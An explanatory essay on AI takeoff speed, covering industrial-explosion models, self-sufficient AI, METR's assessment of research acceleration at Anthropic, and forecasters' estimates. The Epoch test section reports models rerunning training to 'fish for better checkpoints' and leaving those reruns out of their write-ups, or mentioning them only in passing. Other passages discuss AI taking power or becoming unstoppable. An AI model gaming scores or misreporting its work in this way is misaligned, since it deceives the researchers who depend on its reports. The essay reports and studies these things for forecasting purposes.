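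Construction delays sacrifice more output when an economy is growing fast. If output doubles every ten months, machinery that sits idle in an unfinished factory for two years could have more than doubled in that time if it had been put to use. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to need three to six months. Since materials arrive gradually, they would wait about half that time on average.

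The transition from the present economy would be slower than any of these figures. In Binder's model, investors first compete for scarce machinery and construction workers, which pushes up the prices of physical goods. Overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

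A reader of the analysis objected that chips might be a bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could start building more of them early. This reply works well for an economy that already has the right mix of capital, but less well for the first doubling. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, despite enormous spending.

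The robots might also wear out too quickly. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, worries more about repairs than about how clever the robots are. He describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). On Binder's figures, that robot would have done $5,000 worth of work and would never earn back its price unless the repair was cheap. Binder argues that hardware is not the bottleneck, because remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. These examples show that a clever controller can do a lot with crude hands, but not whether a robot's hands will last.

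Governments could forbid or restrict the robots, but Binder doubts that they could do so for long, because the factories would move to wherever they were allowed and rivals would fear being left behind. If two equal countries could both grow at his maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. He adds that slow adoption could only delay the explosion, and that a few years' delay is a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Treating the delay as small is reasonable when predicting a date, but people who ask about takeoff speed want to know how long the delay after AGI will be. If robots take five years to spread and industry then doubles every year, impact takeoff is much slower than the doubling time suggests.

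### Self-sufficient AI

A related milestone is AI that could sustain itself without humans. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines this as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and construct buildings to house them. Eventually they would need new science to get around shortages and survive changes in their environment.

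Cotra proposed this milestone because vague definitions kept people arguing about whether AGI had already arrived. Nobody thinks a chatbot could run a copper mine with no people left, even though someone might sincerely say that it meets a definition of AGI. The milestone is also directly relevant to human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon shut down too.

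The clearer definition exposes a disagreement. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036 and might come within five years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They are picturing the same event, so they disagree about robots, factories and how quickly a very intelligent AI could invent alternatives to them.

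But self-sufficiency is a late milestone for anyone worried about AI taking power, because an AI could control the world while people still did physical jobs for it. Cotra says nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before putting safety measures in place.

AI self-sufficiency also differs from an industrial explosion. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. By Binder's reasoning, if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. Industry could therefore double several times before AI was self-sufficient. An AI population could also be self-sufficient without an explosion, for example if it took a century to double.

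### How anyone would know

Nobody will test whether AIs are self-sufficient by removing all the people, so the evidence has to be indirect. Cotra would like researchers to map everything needed to produce and run AI, list what people still do at each step, and estimate the minimum number of people that a population of millions of AIs needs. Her guess for today is tens of millions. If that number fell to a million and then to a thousand, observers could see self-sufficiency approaching and measure takeoff speed by how fast the number fell, which a single yes-or-no milestone wouldn't allow.

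Counting employees wouldn't be enough to show whether a factory can run without people. A chip factory might keep 500 people only because the law requires it, or depend on five who know something nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it's profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

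A better test would be to keep people out of a mine, a chip factory and a power station for a year, and see whether all three kept running and expanding. They might still depend on spare parts from suppliers that employed people. A successful year also wouldn't show that the machines could keep going for centuries, as mines ran out or after a geomagnetic storm. Cotra expects a period when robots are everywhere, a few people still help in some places, and no one is sure whether those people are replaceable.

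This makes self-sufficient AI partly an outcome measure and partly a capability threshold. Unlike Davidson's threshold for AI that "could readily automate" tasks, it usually requires real robots and factories, so a brilliant model that its owners had not deployed would probably not qualify. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as soon as they can. But the condition still concerns what those machines could do in a situation that hasn't happened. An industrial system is easier to picture and inspect than a mind, but deciding whether it meets the condition still takes judgment.

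### Takeoff or an investment boom

Current figures for physical growth look very different depending on how much of the economy they cover.

| Quantity | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity use | 3% | 23 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% | 8 years |
| Electricity used by data centres | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity used by electric vehicles | 38% | 2.2 years |
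| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% | 1.7 years |

The IEA and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) compiled these figures. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports the one for electric vehicles. Electric vehicles' demand for power grew more than twice as fast as data centres' demand, yet nobody calls that a takeoff. While a new industry is small, it can double quickly by drawing money, materials and workers from the rest of the economy.

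Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's 28,600, and accounted for roughly a twelfth of that year's growth in electricity use. Their use grew by an average of 12% a year in the five years to 2024 and has grown faster since (IEA, *Energy demand from AI*). The IEA expects it to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of world demand, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that in November the agency still thought demand could double. That would be a large investment boom. The biggest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, but it warned that the pace depends on the mood of investors.

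Total electricity use is the important figure for takeoff. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity use will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, and that demand in the United States will grow by close to 2% a year. Binder's model, which is based on the American economy, has electricity doubling in four years, or about 19% a year, and then growing by about 41% a year. Several years of such growth in American electricity use would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom, especially if steel and machinery kept pace and the number of industrial workers didn't. The first year or two would be ambiguous, since Binder expects the explosion to begin as an investment boom, possibly with more people working in factories.

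Robot counts need more care because they can include robots that aren't doing productive work. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted five million industrial robots in use in 2025, including over 600,000 installed that year. It also counted almost 250,000 service robots sold to businesses, but far fewer humanoids. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that research institutions and companies collecting training data bought many of the humanoids, so those robots weren't doing productive work.

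Humanoid sales have since risen steeply, but counts differ so much that a forecasting question about sales would need a named source. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and a Chinese alliance's count of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (廖 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). That is more than the roughly 38,000 that Counterpoint, one of the two research firms, counted worldwide in the first nine months (Infox.ru 2026, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*).

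The number of humanoid robots could grow very fast without a takeoff. Bank of America expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030, nearly doubling every year. If each of those 1.2 million robots worked around the clock and did the work of four people, they would replace about five million workers, well under 1% of the world's workforce. Lee still regards humanoids as an early sign, because they could take over the last few tasks that specialised machines leave to people. Binder expects an automated economy to rely mostly on arms, self-driving excavators and other machines that don't need to look human, so a count of humanoids could leave out much of the automation. The share of robot production done by robots would be more informative than the number of robots, but no agency publishes it.

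None of these measures shows how capable AI is. The IEA estimates that the energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, which would have been enough for about 15 times as many tasks if the tasks had stayed the same. But people have moved to more demanding uses, some of which need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. A superintelligence could therefore appear in existing data centres without any unusual rise in power use. If it then developed microscopic machines that copy themselves, a route to self-sufficiency that Cotra takes seriously, people might get no warning from the robot statistics either.

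## The speed of AI research

If AI can become far more capable without an unusual rise in electricity use or robot production, the first measurable sign of takeoff should appear inside AI companies. Their researchers already use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results. People can measure takeoff by how much this help speeds up AI research, before AI has affected battery prices or world output.

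Estimates of the speed-up differ partly because people use the word for three different quantities. *Coding speed-up* is how much faster programmers finish their work with AI than without it. *Research speed-up* is how much faster a company finds better ways to build AI. *Growth in ability* is how fast the models improve, which depends on computing power as well as on research.

### Ten times the coding speed

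Suppose a typical research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four weeks writing code, two weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and four weeks waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. Suppose also that half of the improvement in models comes from research and half from training them with more computing power.

| | Without AI | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
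|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 0 |
| Thinking | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Waiting for experiments | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Whole project | 10 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Research speed-up | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Growth in ability | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If programmers worked ten times as fast, the models would improve only 1.3 times as fast, and making programmers infinitely fast would add hardly anything more. Starting more projects at once doesn't help if they all need the same chips. Even if AI did both the programming and the thinking instantly, projects would still take four weeks, and ability would grow 1.75 times as fast as before.

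Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, likewise argues that doubling overall progress would require AI to make the research work far more than twice as fast. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

A company can get around the limit by running fewer, better experiments. If AI made coding ten times as fast and halved both the thinking time and the number of experiments, the project would take 3.4 weeks and ability would grow about twice as fast. The AI Futures Project calls skill at choosing and interpreting experiments "research taste". In its model, further gains in coding matter less as the supply of chips for experiments becomes the limit, and the fastest takeoffs usually depend on improvements in taste.

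### From faster coding to the Automated Coder

In August 2026 the project's forecasters added a way to predict the Automated Coder from coding speed-up, partly because they couldn't tell what time horizon would correspond to that milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. They subtract one because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The time left is then:

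months = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

- u is the coding speed-up today.
- U is the speed-up that corresponds to an Automated Coder.
- d is the number of months that u − 1 takes to double.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. The speedup minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On this path programmers work three times as fast after five months, five times as fast after ten and 17 times as fast after 20. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

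Changing one of his values at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated Coder needs 32 | 25 |

Nobody has measured the required speed-up, but its exact value makes little difference to the forecast, because exponential growth goes from 20 to 32 in under four months. The project's full model gives 32, and the forecasters lowered it to 20 because companies can also use AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people would. They consider the required speed-up much less uncertain than the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Today's speed-up matters far more, and estimates of it range from almost no speed-up to fourfold.

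### Surveys and trials

The low figure comes from a trial by METR, the nonprofit that also measures time horizons. The trial found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these results were too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo therefore treats 1.04 as a rough lower bound.

The high figure comes from an April 2026 staff survey by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The answers had a geometric mean of 4. Kokotajlo also took into account a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. The gain for coding alone was presumably larger.

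Anthropic's surveys are also evidence about the doubling time. Reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. But the later survey followed the release of Mythos Preview, a model ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that growth had been slower.

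Lifland and his co-authors admit that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but point out that a constant bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. If staff always reported three times the true excess, the true excess would have grown from about 0.08 to 1, which is still twelvefold. But the current speed-up would be 2 instead of 4, and the Automated Coder would be eight months further away. The bias may also have varied, since people might exaggerate more than usual when they have just received an exciting new model.

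Speed-ups can also overstate how much AI helps research. A programmer with AI may make a chart in five minutes that would once have taken two hours, a 24-fold speed-up, but might not have bothered to make it without AI.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic has published almost nothing about how it conducted the survey or how it interprets the fourfold figure. Redwood still regards careful surveys of staff and managers as one of the best ways to assess the speed-up, especially for models that a company hasn't released. METR (2026) likewise considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence about risk, because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity.

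Trials avoid relying on people's impressions, but programmers who will work without AI are becoming hard to find. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave all participants AI and varied which model they used. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

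That figure compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. It also covers just one well-defined task, with a result that a computer can time. A better model might help a researcher far less in deciding which of 20 ideas to test on the company's chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about growth in ability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica adds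 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

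When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

A company could improve its models faster without any help from AI, by hiring more researchers, buying more chips or having a lucky year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's report.

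This surprised them because, three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November 2026. They stress that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

In the ten-week example, instant coding would raise growth in ability to only 1.3. If METR is right about AI's contribution, either experiments delay real projects less than in the example, or AI already helps people choose and interpret experiments. AI's contribution may also be smaller than METR estimates, since METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain.

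METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". It also did not find any bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, a point Mowshowitz emphasises.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table describing what it couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so an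 outside researcher who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

The assessment also had a gap and a conflict of interest, both of which METR disclosed. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

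### A threshold that a company can expect to cross

Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, which sets two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

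The threshold doesn't require judging how intelligent a system is, but people can still dispute whether it has been met. The measured acceleration was 1.9, slightly below the threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The policy also compares progress with the pace before AI contributed much. If AI was already helping in the later part of METR's comparison period, it had already raised the earlier pace, and the true acceleration is larger than measured. The second condition is also unclear about whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

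In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating the company's research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

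In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1, the main filing for the listing, to say it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

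Letting a company act on expectations makes sense for a safety rule, because measurements arrive late and one doubling may quickly follow another. But it makes the threshold less useful for dating the start of takeoff, since two companies with identical models could cross it months apart if one had more optimistic forecasters.

### An invention that AI failed to match

A test by Epoch AI suggests how far AI still was in October 2026 from doing research unaided. In the test, described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the AI had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that it hadn't seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

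Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by adapting techniques it already had access to, but its version made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded the part that broke the rules, Sol's figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. The time people spend checking false claims reduces how much AI speeds up research.

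The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better probably because they had seen the paper in training, not because they were better at inventing methods. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the paper's method. Neither model fully matched the original result, so carrying out a known idea was still difficult for them.

Epoch's result is compatible with METR's because AI can save researchers weeks of engineering even if it can't produce a good idea on its own, as the instant-coding column of the example shows. The test covers only one paper and a few models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

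In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature. If so, research speed-up could rise sharply and then stop mattering, because good ideas would be scarce and AI would not supply them.

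### Several years of progress in one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden consider a company whose AI has fully automated AI research and improves its own software without any extra chips. They guess that there is about a 60% chance that the company would make more than three years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

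A normal year of progress in this measure includes gains from both more computing power and better software. In the explosion, software has to provide all of the progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold improvement and ten years is a ten-billion-fold improvement.

How many years of AI progress fit into one year depends on how fast research goes when AI first takes over the research, how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The last of these decides whether progress accelerates. Suppose software becomes 2^1.2 times as efficient each time cumulative research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. If the first doubling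 takes a month, ten doublings, or three years of progress, take just over six months.

If each doubling of effort makes software only 2^0.8 times as efficient, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 19% longer than the one before, and the same thousandfold improvement takes about two years.

Small differences in the returns to research determine whether AI progress explodes or gradually slows, and researchers know those returns only roughly. The AI Futures Project says Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on past trends in software efficiency, and thinks it is better to estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves. Both methods estimate the pace of progress, so two people can compare their forecasts without agreeing on where superintelligence begins.

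### Reading the speed-up from outside

If AI research is among the first kinds of work that AI speeds up, its pace should change before battery prices, robot numbers or world output do. This seems to have happened. METR found that the pace doubled at Anthropic in a year when battery prices rose and world electricity use was growing by less than 4%, so the physical measures alone would have shown no sign of takeoff.

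But a few companies hold almost all the evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public has mostly had to rely on AI companies for details about the technology and its risks. METR could measure the acceleration because Anthropic invited it in, and METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A company that wanted to hide a lead could refuse access, and its released models might not show how fast its internal ones were improving.

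Measuring how fast AI ability grows still requires a capability scale. "Twice as fast" means that scores rose by twice as many points a year, which is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after. If the 20-point gain represents no more improvement than the 10-point gain, progress hasn't accelerated.

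The benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated, which probably hides some acceleration. They mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how well the results carry over to messier work. Coding speed-up doesn't need a capability scale because it is measured in hours, which stay the same however capable a model is, but it is the least direct measure of what people want to know about takeoff.

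## What forecasters predict under each kind of definition

Scott Alexander has forecast takeoff under four definitions that share a starting event, so the differences between the answers come only from where takeoff ends. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the starting event is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. These were Alexander's estimates as of June 2026:

| Takeoff ends when | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
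|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | – |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

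The choice of ending makes little difference if takeoff is fast but much more if it is slow, since the 25% figures range only from one to three years and the 75% figures from 10 to 50.

The three ten-year medians are not independent, because the one for the point of no return is what Alexander calls a "hand-wavey" combination of the others. The estimate for jobs is based on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most work, but it is shorter because AI has spread faster so far. Alexander concludes that AI will probably surpass the top geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

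Most forecasts cover only one definition, and different people make them at different times, so it is much harder to tell how much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from the definitions.

### Months from weak AGI to superintelligence

In the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be…*, casens (2021) asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. To count as superintelligent, the AI only has to match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021. In November 2024 the median answer was 42 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 12 to 142 months. The median fell to 30 months by July 2025, rose to 33 that October, and was 28 in July 2026, when the middle half ran from 8 to 117 months.

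The range is more informative than the median because it includes takeoffs of less than a year and of nearly ten years. In July 2025, forecasters also gave a 12% chance to a takeoff of more than 50 years.

These answers also fit badly with others on the same platform. In July 2026, Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was September 2027, and adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence. But the median date for the "first general AI system", which has to pass stricter tests than weak AGI, was November 2030, ten months after that. Part of the explanation is that when two forecasts both have a long tail of late dates, the median of the total is usually later than the sum of the medians. The forecasters also differed, since about 1,900 people had answered the question about general AI and only 357 the one about superintelligence.

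Matthew Barnett's older question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be…* (2020), has the same starting event but ends with a "superintelligent oracle", an AI that answers questions. Its median was 20 months in late 2024, 22 months shorter than the median for superintelligent AI, and 22 months in October 2025, about ten months shorter. A shorter median seems reasonable if answering questions is easier than doing every task, but the gap shrank even though the definitions hadn't changed, so it is at best a rough guide to how much harder one milestone is than the other.

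### The AI Futures Project's intervals

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than one year after an Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive in less than three. The project's model, with Lifland's settings, gave 26% and 43%. Lifland's three-year figure is much higher than the model's because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with automating the wider economy.

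In the model's median case, better research taste can't sustain an acceleration by itself, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also expected takeoff to be somewhat faster than the model predicted, but he trusted its takeoff predictions less than its timeline predictions.

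Forecasters can change their dates a lot without changing their view of takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their median dates for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the time between the two milestones hardly changed.

The project's scenario, AI 2027, depicted AI advancing from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

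In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. All of them now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

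These are forecasts of dates, but together they imply a short interval between a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI. Suppose, using invented numbers within the forecasts' range, that the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is 70% for the researcher and 50% for TED-AI. If TED-AI never comes first, then it also arrives by that date in five out of seven futures where the researcher does.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes this step. METR's evidence concerns AI research, which many people with long timelines already accepted that AI might automate. They doubt that such an AI could quickly master other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but expects TED-AI to follow quickly once one exists.

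Tadepalli also describes the project's forecast as "superintelligence in 2027", though the project reserves that word for AI far beyond TED-AI.

### An expert survey from 2012–13

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 with 170 responses. Respondents were told to assume that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, then estimated how soon it would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30.

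The 75% owes a lot to who answered.

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |

All four groups had the same definition, but the median estimate among attendees of the AGI conferences was 40 percentage points higher than among the most cited authors. People who attend a conference on AGI are probably more likely than most researchers to expect rapid progress towards it, and this group supplied over two-fifths of the responses.

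### Forecasts of world output

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output…* (2018) uses Christiano's definition. In April 2025, forecasters gave a 57% chance to a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling…* (2022) uses longer intervals. In September 2025, forecasters gave a 61% chance that the eight-year doubling would come first.

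A four-year doubling can come first only if it happens. But as of October 2025, forecasters on *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles…* (WilliamKiely, 2020) gave only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. The 57% and 43% are compatible if there is at least a 14% chance that the first such doubling comes after 2050. Some people may also have answered Christiano's question assuming that takeoff would happen, and judged only which kind it would be.

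The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in December 2024 to 43% ten months later. The number of forecasters rose only from 91 to 92 in that time, so the change came mostly from people revising their answers or from how the platform weights them.

In autumn 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for the first year of 30% world growth was March 2051, which implies a nearly 50% chance of such a year by 2050. That is hard to reconcile with the 34% chance of a four-year doubling by then. If output grows 30% in one year, it doubles over four years as long as growth in the other three years averages just over 15%. Growth could reach 30% too late for a doubling to finish by 2050, or fall back immediately afterwards, but these outcomes would have to be fairly likely to explain the gap.

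In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world…*, forecasters predict the time from AGI to the first year of 25% economic growth. Their median was 3.4 years in July 2026, almost the same as in October 2025. In October, they gave a 25% chance that growth would reach that rate at least 1.6 years *before* AGI, which might happen if AI transformed the economy while still failing some of the tests for AGI.

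A smaller group of 35 forecasters gave a median forecast of 7.4% for the world's average annual economic growth five years after AGI. If the average covers those five years, both answers could be right, because one year of 25% growth and four years of 3% average 7.4%. But growth would then have to return to normal immediately after the fastest year on record.

### How much the wording matters

The largest known effect of wording on forecasts comes from surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for AI that could fully automate every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116.

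An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore seems to come mostly from how people think about the two descriptions. "Every occupation" may make them think of priests and politicians, while "every task" may suggest a list of technical problems. The gap is also much larger than the 13 years by which the date for tasks came forward between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after a year of news about AI.

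The 352 researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) also predicted that full automation of labour would come much later than AI able to do every task. They put full automation 122 years away.

In a takeoff, superintelligence could therefore arrive before machines can do every job. If it came 30 years after machines could do every task, it would arrive in 2077, 39 years before the date researchers gave for machines that could do every job.

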